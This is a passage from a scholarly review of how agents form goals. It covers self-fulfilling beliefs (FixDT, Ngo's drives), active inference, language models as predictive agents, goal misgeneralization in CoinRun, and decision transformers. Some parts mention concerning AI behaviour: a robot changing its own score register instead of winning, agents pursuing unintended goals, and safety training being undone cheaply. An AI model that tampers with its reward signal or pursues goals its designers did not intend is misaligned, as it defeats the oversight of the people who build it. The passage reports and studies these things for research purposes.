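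A forecaster can avoid these incentives by ignoring its own influence whenever it adjusts a forecast. It takes the current probability as given, moves its forecast to match, and repeats, as the robot did starting from 0.6 and 0.4. Treutlein and Hudson showed in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this procedure converges to a nearby fixed point if the map's slope there is between −1 and 1. The robot's map has a slope of 0 at 0 and 1, but 1.5 at one half, so credences move away from one half.

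They suggest that a system trained on historical data might come to predict in this way, because its predictions cannot change the past and it gains nothing by trying to influence events. They consider such a system safer than one that maximises its score, partly because it does not optimise its choice of fixed point. Which fixed point it reaches depends on its starting point and the details of the procedure. This removes the utility function, but whether the robot starts the motor then depends on the credence it happened to begin with.

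### Goals as models and as pressures on belief

Ngo wants to keep the idea that actions are self-fulfilling beliefs and drop the utility function that FixDT uses to choose among them. One of his complaints is that a FixDT agent has to find every fixed point of its entire set of beliefs before it can pick the best one.

*On Goal-Models* proposes that an agent has a *goal-model*, which is like a world-model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. It describes utility functions as "global but shallow", since they score every possible world by fairly simple features, and goal-models as "local but deep", since they describe one desired state in detail. A rocket locked on to a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by various distances.

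This works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a large company cannot just steer towards that goal and must first choose between plans. Ngo suggests that people choose plans that best fit their identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful", and adjust their lives to keep those identities true.

A commenter asked where identities come from, and what makes one self-fulfilling identity preferable to another. Ngo answered that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that this preference ultimately comes from what their brain chemistry rewarded in the past. People can then hold on to an established identity through a lot of punishment, even torture. On this account, past reward shaped the person's goals, but the person doesn't consult a record of it when choosing.

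Ngo's later account of agents as webs of beliefs tries to explain how a goal changes what an agent does. He imagines someone who might train for a race next month. Training would raise their chance of winning from 0.04 to 0.36. Their credence that they will train is 0.25, so their credence in winning is 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12. They then represent their goal as an unrealistically high credence in winning, 0.28, and adjust their other beliefs to fit. If they keep their beliefs about how much training helps, their credence in training has to rise to 0.75, because 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.28. Since this credence is self-fulfilling, they are now three times as likely to train.

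Ngo finds two faults in this. The first is that someone who wants to win, and has no reason not to train, should train for certain. The 0.75 probability of training merely reflects the arbitrary numbers in the example. The second is that the person can set the goal too high. If even certain training gives only a 0.36 chance of winning, a credence of 0.5 in winning cannot be consistent with the evidence. To keep that credence, the person would have to change some other belief, for example by overestimating how much training helps, and the error could spread to their other beliefs.

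He therefore replaces the fixed credence with a *drive*, a pressure that pushes a credence upwards, in this case the credence in winning. The person's beliefs about the effects of training hardly move, because evidence holds them in place. But the credence in training can move freely, because any value it takes will come true. It can rise to nearly 1, and the credence in winning then settles near 0.36.

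To illustrate with numbers that are not Ngo's, suppose the drive is strong enough to push the person's estimate of their chances after training from 0.36 to 0.46 before the evidence stops it. They train but are overconfident by 0.10. If a drive one tenth as strong distorts the estimate by one tenth as much, they still train but are overconfident by only 0.01. Ngo describes a fully rational agent as the limit of this process, in which the drives are too weak to distort any belief but still determine what the agent does.

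Ngo thinks that people's drives are probably desires that evolution built in, and that they act on simple beliefs such as "I won't be stressed this evening". Their influence then spreads to beliefs such as "I'll finish my dissertation soon". On his view, finishing the dissertation is a goal because the person's credence in it responds to these drives. Every belief responds to them to some extent, so Ngo treats the difference between a goal and a plain belief as a matter of degree.

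### Defining actions and goals without a utility function

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* tries to define actions and goals for any system that predicts itself and can affect the world. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the system holds it. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because whenever the speaker believes it, the speaker's arm grabs the glass.

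As the essay acknowledges, this definition is too broad. "I will be hydrated" may also be self-fulfilling, but being hydrated is a consequence of an action, since the belief comes true only because the speaker drinks. The essay therefore counts as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the system's other beliefs affect its body or machinery. Once we know what the speaker believes about grabbing the glass, also knowing their belief about being hydrated doesn't help us predict how their arm will move.

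A goal, such as being hydrated, is an outcome that the system expects and believes depends on its actions. Freezing is not a goal because the system doesn't expect to freeze, even though it could bring this about.

One problem with this definition is that people also expect unwelcome results of their actions. A runner who plans to train hard may be almost certain that her legs will ache tomorrow, and whether they ache depends on her training. By this definition, aching legs are one of her goals. The definition can't distinguish them from a goal such as winning, because its only criteria are what she expects and whether it depends on her. Ngo's drives could distinguish them, because a drive may be raising her credence in winning but not in sore legs.

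The essay points out a gap concerning long-term goals. Future Olympic champions probably don't start out expecting to win a medal, so winning one is not yet a goal by this definition. As a prototype, the essay suggests that such people have a bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal", strong enough that their beliefs about their diet and exercise change to fit it rather than the reverse. In a predictor made up of many smaller predictors, the bias might consist of giving some more influence than others, but nobody has worked out the details.

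The essay also argues that capable systems will tend to develop self-models because they have to deal with others who are modelling them. It gives the example of a chess player who blunders and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed. The player quickly makes another move and acts indifferent, since a long pause might alert the opponent. To do this, the player has to imagine how they look to the opponent. According to one theory of human evolution, such social demands drove much of the growth of human intelligence. The essay argues that training language models to satisfy users puts similar pressure on them to model what users expect of them.

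This is a plausible reason to expect self-models, but it doesn't show that goals come from them. The chess player hides the blunder to win, and had that goal before considering the opponent's view. The essay acknowledges that such reasoning about other players usually serves an underlying utility function. Its conclusion that the self-model supplies the goals depends on its further claim that language models are nothing but predictors.

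### Whether something else does a utility function's work

FixDT uses the utility function to choose between futures that would each come true if the agent expected them. Any model without a utility function needs another way to choose between them. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short essay on the same problem, gives the example of self-confidence. Someone who believes they can improve will work at it and become competent, while someone who believes they can't will not try. The essay recommends choosing the most productive of such beliefs, which, like Antill's advice, requires a standard for comparing them.

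A starting credence can determine what the robot does without any such standard, but it is a poor substitute for a goal. The robot that starts at 0.6 ends up running its motor. If a fault briefly lowers its credence to 0.4, it will update towards 0 and leave the motor off, and it has no mechanism for restoring the earlier outcome. A goal-directed agent would adjust to the fault.

Drives do better on this point, but they also look much more like utilities. Suppose the person has one drive towards winning the race and another towards rest. Training would raise their chance of winning by 0.32 and lower their chance of a restful month by 0.4, from 0.9 to 0.5. If the drive towards winning has strength 3 and the drive towards rest has strength 2, the net push towards training is 3 × 0.32 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they train. If the drives are equally strong, the push is negative and they don't. Making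 both drives a thousand times weaker changes neither result.

A maximiser whose utility function gave 3 points for winning and 2 for rest would make the same choice. Ngo anticipates this, remarking that one might be able to define an agent's utility function by what it would choose in the limit of very small drives, as long as all the drives shrink in proportion. In simple cases like this one, the strengths of the drives are the utilities, so an agent that stores them comes close to having an explicit utility function.

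The match breaks down when an agent can get stuck. Suppose a drive adds 0.05 to the robot's credence at every update. A robot that starts at 0 stops at a credence of about 0.06 and starts the motor only about 1% of the time, while one with the same drive and motor that starts at 0.6 climbs to 1 and runs it. No utility function that scores only whether the motor runs could explain both choices, since both robots could have reached either fixed point. A drive of 0.1 would take either robot to 1, but weakening the drives makes the problem worse. In the limit of weak drives, which was supposed to yield a utility function, the starting credence therefore determines what the robot does.

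Ngo recognises that belief webs may get stuck like this. He tentatively proposes that the agent explore hypothetical situations without interference from its present beliefs, and gradually move towards a better one. An agent that could always do so would behave more like a maximiser. Its drives would then consistently determine which outcomes it reached, as a utility function does.

Drives still require less specification than the utility function Ngo set out to remove. A designer, or evolution, would only have to attach them to a few simple beliefs, and the agent would work out the rest from what it knew about the world and itself, so nobody would have to score cathedrals or dissertations in advance. But the agent would still have a built-in direction, much as Velleman's theory needed a built-in drive towards self-understanding.

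### Can an agent predict what it is deciding?

All these models let an agent have a credence about its own next action. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that it shouldn't have one while it is still deciding, a view Levi describes as deliberation crowding out prediction.

One of Spohn's arguments relies on the idea that a person's credence shows in the odds at which they will bet. Suppose Nora would rather go to the cinema than the opera, by a margin worth $4 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she goes to the opera. She would gain $5, which is more than the $4 that going to the cinema is worth to her over the opera, so she takes the bet and goes to the opera. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the odds are the same, but she would gain only $2, so she refuses. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, not the odds, so no betting odds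 reveal how likely she thinks she is to go to the opera.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz replies that the offer changes what Nora is likely to do, so it cannot measure how likely she was to do it before. He argues that this is a reason to stop equating credences with betting odds, not a reason to deny that she has a credence. In principle, one could avoid the problem by asking her to commit to a price before she knows whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. If she has no idea which, the deal gives her no extra reason to go to the opera or to stay away.

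Levi's own argument starts from a bet on the cinema, the option Nora prefers. She can be sure of winning by going there, so she should be willing to pay up to the full amount the bet pays out. If her betting odds reveal her credence, she is certain that she will go to the cinema. But then, Levi holds, the opera is no longer an option for her, so there is no option left for the principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts that Nora could coherently have credences about her options, provided that she doesn't use them to evaluate those options. He calls such credences "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

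Rabinowicz thinks credences about one's own choices can be useful. If Nora thinks she is very unlikely to go to the opera, she can save time by not studying the programme. Such credences also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known story, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will flee to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for him there. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more he expects Death to be there, and the better Damascus looks. As he starts to lean towards Damascus, the reverse happens. His predicament would be hard to describe without giving him credences about what he will choose.

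In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek also rejects Levi's thesis, objecting that credences would have to vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, consider this harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it, and is now thinking about new evidence. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, because she is between credences. They treat deliberation as a similar kind of updating, and think that much of the dispute is about what people mean by "credence".

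If they are right, Levi's thesis is only a small problem for FixDT. Demski's agent doesn't need a credence about its action before it decides. It starts with the map, which describes what would happen if it held each credence, and it acquires a credence by choosing a fixed point. The thesis is a bigger problem for Ngo's runner, whose deliberation starts with a 0.25 credence that they will train and consists in raising it.

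The philosopher James Joyce agrees with Velleman that people's beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling. In *Levi on causal decision theory*, Joyce argues that we need these beliefs to explain what causes an action, but that they do not help to justify it. Defenders of the self-prediction models must also claim that a suitable prediction amounts to a decision. Someone could reject that claim and still think that deliberating agents can predict themselves.

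Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, takes that position. She imagines paying neuroscientists to make her decide, every morning at 7:30, to go for a walk. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, while remaining confident that they will change her mind. At 7:30 she thinks "eh, fine" and goes. Her confidence didn't stop her from deciding, but it wasn't the decision, which she still had to make at 7:30. FixDT can accommodate this case because the neuroscientists will get her to walk whatever she believes, so her belief, like a belief about the sunrise, doesn't count as an action.

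In Hieronymi's other, harder example, a trusted friend tells her that she will adopt a child. She believes it, but she has not decided to adopt and does not yet see the reasons for adopting that her friend expects her to see. Her belief may well make adoption more likely, for instance by leading her to take the idea seriously. By the self-predictor definition, it would then be at least a candidate for an action. For Hieronymi, she will have decided only when she settles whether to adopt, using considerations that she takes to count in favour of it. Her friend's word is evidence that she will adopt, but it doesn't give her a reason to.

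## Active inference: goals written as predictions

Most models of actions as self-fulfilling beliefs are still rough. Neuroscience has a more developed theory along similar lines called *active inference*, which grew out of Karl Friston's work. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either change its beliefs to fit the world or move the body to make the prediction come true.

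In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs, illustrates the idea to Filan with a cup of tea. Someone expects to be holding the cup in a few seconds but is not holding it yet, so the prediction is in error. They can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Their brain works out where their muscles would most likely be if they were holding it, down to the individual fibres.

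Filan objects that eyes and muscles seem to work in opposite directions, since eyes send signals to the brain and muscles receive them. Kulveit thinks this difference arises only at the boundary with the outside world. A muscle that could not move and only signalled how contracted it was would work like an eye. The brain might predict a contraction of 0.75 and receive a signal of 0.6, just as it might receive a signal of less light than it predicted. If the muscle then gained the ability to contract until it matched the prediction, it would become a means of action, although the brain would send it the same signal as before. Kulveit says neuroscientists largely accept that brains predict their sensory input, but disagree about whether the same mechanism produces actions.

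### Surprise and free energy

In this theory, the *surprise* of an observation is −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. With natural logarithms, an observation the agent considered certain has a surprise of 0, and one it gave a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.693.

Ideally, an agent would update its beliefs exactly as Bayes's rule requires. But that means adding up probabilities over every state the world might be in, which is usually too much work. As Levine explains, an active-inference agent instead considers a simpler set of possible beliefs and adopts the one with the lowest *variational free energy*:

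free energy = surprise of the observation + KL(belief, exact answer)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the belief matches the exact answer and positive otherwise. The agent can calculate the total without working out the exact answer.

Suppose Tom wakes up at night and doesn't know whether the heating is on or off. He thinks each is equally likely, and expects to feel cold 20% of the time if it is on and 80% of the time if it is off. His overall probability of feeling cold is therefore 0.5, so if he does feel cold, the surprise is 0.693. If he still thought on and off were equally likely, the KL term would be 0.223 and his free energy 0.916. By concluding that the heating is 80% likely to be off, he reduces the KL term to zero.

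His free energy is still 0.693, and he can't lower it by changing his beliefs any further. But feeling warm would have been just as surprising, so he has no reason yet to turn on the heating.

### Choosing a room

To explain action, the theory adds a *goal distribution*, g, which gives high probabilities to the observations the agent would like to make. Levine gives the example of an animal that assigns almost all of this probability to having a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold then has a high surprise, so the animal reaches for a coat. The agent compares policies by their *expected free energy* and chooses one with a low score:

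expected free energy = expected surprise under g − expected information gain

The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world from its observations. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and colleagues describe the same two parts as expected value and expected information gain.

Suppose an agent has to pick a hotel room for one night, with g(warm) = 0.9 and g(cold) = 0.1. The surprise under g is 0.105 for warmth and 2.303 for cold. Room A is warm 80% of the time, and its temperature reveals nothing about anything else. Room B is warm only if its boiler works, and there is a 50% chance that it does. A night there would reveal whether the boiler works, an information gain of 0.693 nats.

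Room A: 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 − 0 = 0.545

Room B: 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 − 0.693 = 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511

The agent picks Room B. An agent that looked one step ahead and maximised the expected value of log g would pick Room A, where that value is −0.545, compared with −1.204 in Room B.

A maximiser might also try Room B if it were staying longer. Suppose the state of the boiler never changes. An agent that starts in Room B can stay there if the boiler works and move to Room A if it doesn't, so it has a 50% chance of warmth on the first night and a 90% chance on every later one. Over five nights it can expect 4.1 warm nights, compared with 4 if it stays in Room A. A maximiser values knowing whether the boiler works because that helps it choose a room later, whereas the active-inference agent accepts a lower chance of warmth to find out even on a one-night stay. Levine describes this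 as a substitute for planning far ahead that takes less computation. The agent doesn't have to work out how it will use the information, but for the same reason it will sometimes give up a chance of warmth for information it can never use.

### Translating goals into utilities

Levine sets the two pictures of an agent side by side. Both have a world-model and a policy, but the maximiser has a utility function where the active predictor has a goal distribution. To translate between them, we can set

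u(τ) = Σ log g(x)

where the sum runs over the observations x in the course of events τ. Minimising expected surprise under g is then the same as maximising expected utility. The translation also works in reverse for any bounded utility function on observations. If warmth has a utility of 2.197 and cold has 0, taking exponentials gives 9 and 1, and dividing by their total gives 0.9 and 0.1.

The translation covers only utility functions that depend on observations and add up over time. Omohundro's chess robot illustrates the first restriction. If its goal is a distribution over readings of its register, the robot can satisfy that goal either by winning games or by changing the number. Filan similarly asks why someone who predicts seeing the cup of tea in their hand doesn't just look at a photograph of it there. Kulveit answers that a still photograph wouldn't fit the person's world-model.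 A better illusion might fit it, though. In the rubber-hand experiments, people come to react to a fake hand as their own when a researcher strokes it in time with their hidden real hand. Some versions of the theory define the goal over states of the world instead, which helps as long as the agent infers those states correctly.

The translation also leaves out the information term. In expected utility theory, doubling all of Alice's utilities for fruit changes none of her choices. But doubling the utilities in the hotel example changes g to about 0.988 for warmth and 0.012 for cold. Room A's advantage in expected surprise doubles from 0.659 to 1.318, while Room B's information term stays at 0.693, so the agent switches to Room A. Its goal distribution therefore has to specify how much it wants warmth compared with knowledge, as well as compared with cold.

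### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) study what happens as these preferences grow stronger in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*. They give each state a reward R and make its probability in the goal distribution proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how strongly the agent wants reward. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several plans tie on expected reward, the agent picks the one that leaves the most possible futures open and, when it can't see the state directly, makes its observations most informative.

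Even in this limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose optimally only when it plans one step ahead. Suppose door 1 leads at random to a left room or a right room, each with a left and a right button. The button that matches the room gives a reward of 10, and the other gives nothing. Door 2 gives a certain reward of 6. An agent that can see which room it is in before pressing a button should take door 1 and collect 10. But the standard version compares fixed sequences of actions, such as "door 1, then the left button", which earns only 5 on average, so it takes door 2. A newer version, *sophisticated inference*, works backwards from the last choice, as Gustafsson's job candidate did, and takes door 1. Da Costa and colleagues prove that it maximises reward over any finite number of steps in the same limit. In their proofs, they assume that the agent knows how its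 actions affect the world and infers its current state exactly.

They also point out that people explore and keep their options open, which a simple reward-maximiser would not always do. But exploration often brings more reward later, so we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether people value information for its own sake.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with a method from reinforcement learning. In *control as inference*, an agent assumes that its behaviour will turn out to be optimal and infers from this which actions it will take. Reward enters through a separate variable that represents optimality, so the agent's model of the world can remain accurate. Active inference builds preferences into the model, which biases it towards predicting what the agent wants. If this bias is moved from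 the overall probabilities of observations to their probabilities given states, the two methods have exactly the same objective when control as inference can observe the state directly. The information term then disappears, so whether an agent is curious depends on where its designer encodes its preferences.

### The dark room

A common objection to the theory is that an agent seeking only to avoid surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The standard replies are that the agent has a goal distribution and that it values information.

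We can test these replies by adding a cellar to the hotel that is always cold and dark. If the agent measured surprise by its own predictions instead of by the goal distribution g, the cellar would score 0, Room A 0.500 and Room B 0.693, so the agent would choose the cellar. Subtracting the information gain lowers Room B's score to 0, which only ties it with the cellar. In general, the information term can't lower a room's score below zero, and a perfectly predictable room already scores zero. When the agent measures surprise by g again, the cellar scores 2.303 and the agent avoids it. The goal distribution therefore answers the objection, but the information term alone doesn't.

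The information term also has a weaker basis than its supporters have suggested. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended the free energy of perception to future observations in what they consider the most natural way, and found that the result gave agents no reason to explore. In the hotel example, with exact inference, this extended free energy is just the expected surprise, which favours Room A. To get expected free energy, one has to subtract the information gain as an extra step. Curiosity therefore doesn't follow from minimising surprise, though it may still be good to build into an agent.

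Kulveit agrees that a system without preferences would explore a little and then mostly make its surroundings more predictable. Animals do more, Kulveit argues, because evolution fixed some of their predictions, such as the one about body temperature, so that evidence cannot revise them. Other goals can then develop through learning. A person who has learned to wear a jacket in cold weather expects to have one on when they go out, and that expectation leads them to pick it up. Their genes had to specify something about temperature, but nothing about jackets or careers. These fixed predictions play much the same role as the drives in Ngo's account.

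So the theory still needs a goal from somewhere. A participant in the discussion *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you* describes the goal as a probability distribution that the algorithm takes as a parameter. A designer can supply it, evolution can fix it, or the agent can learn it, but the agent needs it to compare two rooms.

### Wanting without expecting

Friston places active inference within a broader *free-energy principle*, which applies to anything that maintains itself, from a bacterium to a human. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts sensory input, but objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he argues that the principle is a mathematical truth that no experiment could refute, and many of its supporters agree. Theorems can still be useful, so Byrnes judges this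 one by whether it helps anyone understand a brain.

Byrnes thinks describing goals as predictions doesn't help even with a thermostat. Suppose two thermostats control one heater, which runs only when both call for heat. What will happen is easy to work out if we think of them as switches that respond to temperature. Describing them as devices that "predict" a constant temperature and make the prediction come true only complicates the problem. It also obscures the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that approximates a later one.

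Byrnes also objects that learning to predict and learning to act require different methods. Someone who wrongly expects a ball to bounce sees what they should have predicted, but someone whose action turns out badly doesn't see which action would have been best, so they have to learn another way, such as by trial and error. One equation may cover both kinds of learning without describing how a brain does either.

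*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* answers that perception and action are still worth studying together, because they form one system and perception exists to guide action. It defends active inference as a general theory of agency that includes reward maximisation as a limiting case. But it concedes that the free-energy principle does not explain where beliefs about the future come from, and treats active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. Active inference therefore avoids the charge that it is true by definition, but the principle provides no evidence that brains or AI systems work by active inference.

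Byrnes's most relevant objection is that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. Someone with a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose, and a runner who plans to train hard expects aching legs but doesn't want them. The formulas can handle this. In Room B, the agent gives warmth a probability of 0.5 in its predictions and 0.9 in its goal distribution. But then the goal distribution is not what the agent expects, so calling it a prediction is misleading. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley make the separation explicit by giving the agent two models, an accurate one of what is likely and a copy biased towards what it wants. Without this separation, they point out, it is hard to see how the agent could forecast accurately.

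Kulveit suspects that human brains don't fully separate goals from predictions, and that this makes wishful thinking common. A person who hopes to see a friend in a crowd, for instance, may be quicker to mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. If so, human goals are somewhat like predictions, and people's predictions are somewhat less accurate as a result.

### Is the goal distribution a utility function renamed?

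*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) repeats the common claim that active inference needs no explicit reward function because the agent's model already contains its preferred future observations. This is a fair description of where the preferences are stored, but a designer who writes them into the agent as g has still ranked the outcomes in advance. An agent that stores log g and uses it to choose has something very close to an explicit utility function.

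The agent as a whole may still not be a maximiser, because of the information term. Suppose Room C has a boiler that certainly works, and Room D has one that works with probability 0.9. Room C is always warm and the agent learns nothing there, so its score is 0.105. In Room D the expected surprise under g is 0.325, but the value of finding out whether the boiler works is also 0.325, so the score is 0. The agent chooses Room D, which has the lower score, even though it prefers warmth and the only difference in outcome is a risk of cold. Da Costa and colleagues explain that when there is no ambiguity about the state, the agent tries to make its predicted future match its goal distribution, and Room D matches it exactly.

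This choice violates the independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers warmth to cold to prefer guaranteed warmth to a gamble between the two. No utility function that scores only warmth and cold can account for it. Shah's construction would still provide a function that scores the agent's actions, but we could not learn from it what the agent wants. The charge of renaming therefore holds for g but not for expected free energy. The difference is small when preferences are strong, and an agent that gives up guaranteed warmth to learn about a boiler is not obviously better designed than a maximiser.

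### Language models as unusual active-inference agents

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply the theory to language models. They compare training to perception, because a model in training receives text and changes so as to predict it better. But receiving this text is like overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. Someone who heard a woman draw her sword and threaten heretics wouldn't know whether this was history, a fantasy story or a video game. The paper suggests that models state some falsehoods as fact because nothing in their training ties them to one time and place.

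Language models also act, in the sense that people publish their output, follow their plans and feed their text into other software. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the models lack a fast way to perceive the results. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, whereas a model's output might reach the training data of a later model a year afterwards. Filan objects that each word a model produces becomes part of its next input, which already looks like a closed loop. Kulveit agrees but replies that this loop exists only while the model is running and does not change what it learned in training, where most of the text had nothing to do with its own actions.

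The paper lists three ways this loop could tighten. A model's output could end up in its successor's training text, developers could train later versions on conversations with users, or a model could keep learning continuously from people's responses. Kulveit and colleagues predict that models would then become more like agents and learn to change the world to match their predictions. They also expect models to understand themselves better. Someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by looking for their own hair colour, but waving would be quicker. On this account, a self-model develops because a system acts, whereas the rival view to utility maximisation holds that a system's goals come from its self-model.

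Kulveit reports that language models from companies other than OpenAI often called themselves ChatGPT, which fits the idea. Much of the online text about language models concerns ChatGPT, so a model trained on that text should predict that it is ChatGPT. This shows only that models can learn about themselves from text, not that they learn to change the world.

Filan points out that a model trained only to predict text also has no equivalent of a fixed prediction about body temperature. Kulveit agrees, but suggests that later training supplies something similar by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan replies that people can undo the safety training of very large models for less than $100, which would be surprising if that training had fixed anything fundamental. Kulveit answers that people build their world-models around their fixed predictions from birth,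 while developers add a model's fixed predictions after it has formed its world-model, so they don't go as deep.

The paper doesn't give enough support for the prediction that models will learn to change the world. If a new model trains on text that its predecessor influenced, training rewards it for fitting that text, whoever wrote it, and not for influencing future text. The world might still drift towards a model's predictions. Suppose a model overuses a phrase, people pick it up, and the next model uses it even more. If people then got tired of the phrase, later models would learn to use it less, whereas a goal-directed system would try to bring it back. A better test would let a system learn continuously from the effects of its own output, reward it only for accurate predictions, and check whether it works around obstacles that stop those predictions from coming true.

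## Agents built with and without an explicit objective

Engineers always specify something when they build an agent. Whether a working agent is evidence for or against needing a utility function therefore depends on what its designers specified, what it learned, and where its goal is located.

### Rewards and the goals agents learn

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may end up pursuing something other than the reward its designer wrote down, even though that reward seems to be a pre-set objective. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, which was 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored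 the coin and ran to the end.

The designers had specified the correct reward, but the agent had learned to move to the right. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

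Changing the training levels can change an agent's goal while the reward stays the same. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made the CoinRun agent far more likely to pursue it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level even when its position varied only within the last fifth during training.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that trained agents do not generally pursue reward. Reward strengthens whatever processes led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish, which need not involve any thought of reward. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, contrasts this with the writer Gwern's view that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. Both can be right, since an algorithm can adjust a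 network to raise reward while the network itself pursues something else, such as coins or keys. Some agents, such as chess engines, do use a score when they act, because they search ahead for high-scoring moves. Language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen an existing tendency to seek it.

The training method also affects which goal an agent learns. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent can learn the wrong goal when training approximately maximises its average reward, but not when training minimises its worst expected shortfall from the best possible result. For example, if coins are rarely in the middle of a level, an agent that runs past them hardly lowers its average reward but has a large shortfall on those levels. Existing methods for minimising the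 worst shortfall were more robust in experiments, though they did not always find the policy that makes it smallest.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents prefer when training has not settled the matter. They trained 108 agents to find either one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, or two in separate stages. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with unfamiliar colours and shapes. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that

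P(agent reaches A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen over the other object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These agents therefore behaved approximately as if they had utility functions over objects, although nobody had pre-set those functions and the reward did not determine them.

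Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second, and reversing the order of the two stages could significantly change their preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, a choice that a designer could not predict from the reward alone.

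### Asking a predictor for a good result

A decision transformer chooses actions without using a reward function to compare them. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network of the kind used in language models on records of past attempts at a task. For each step, the record gives the situation, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from that point to the end. The network learns to predict the action from the situation and the return-to-go. To use it, someone enters a desired return, and the program carries out the action the network predicts. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 and the network predicts the next action.

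In a small example, Chen and colleagues trained a decision transformer on random walks around a network of points. When given the highest returns as a target, it produced the shortest routes, even though its training data included no expert demonstrations. On video games and simulated robots, it performed about as well as or better than the leading methods that learn from fixed datasets.

The designers specified the rewards used to label the records, and the network learned which actions tend to accompany which returns. The user sets the goal by entering a number. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* points out that such a system has no utility function and may not even be able to report how likely it is to succeed. It also does not reliably choose the action most likely to produce the result.

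One reason is that it mistakes luck for skill. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example in which a safe action always pays 1, while one of two gambles pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, an average of −2.5. The records contain each action equally often. Among the records with a return of exactly 1, two thirds show the safe action and one third show a lucky gamble. A decision transformer asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

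2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that methods of this type find the best policy only under strong conditions, including that the environment is nearly deterministic. Paster and colleagues address this by grouping records by the agent's behaviour, ignoring luck, and labelling each record with its group's average return. A system trained on those labels always chose the safe action.

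Decision transformers also make mistakes about their own later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses, so the best plan is to play three diamonds. But if the training records come from players who chose at random, 1/8 of all games are won with three diamonds and 1/4 are won after starting with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, and a predictor asked to win does so two thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win, but it makes its first choice as if a random player would make the other two.

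In effect, the predictor has the wrong self-model. Douglas and colleagues correct it by retraining the predictor on its own successful games. In the card game, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if every action had some chance of being chosen at the start. When they retrained a tic-tac-toe predictor twice on its own games, its average score moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

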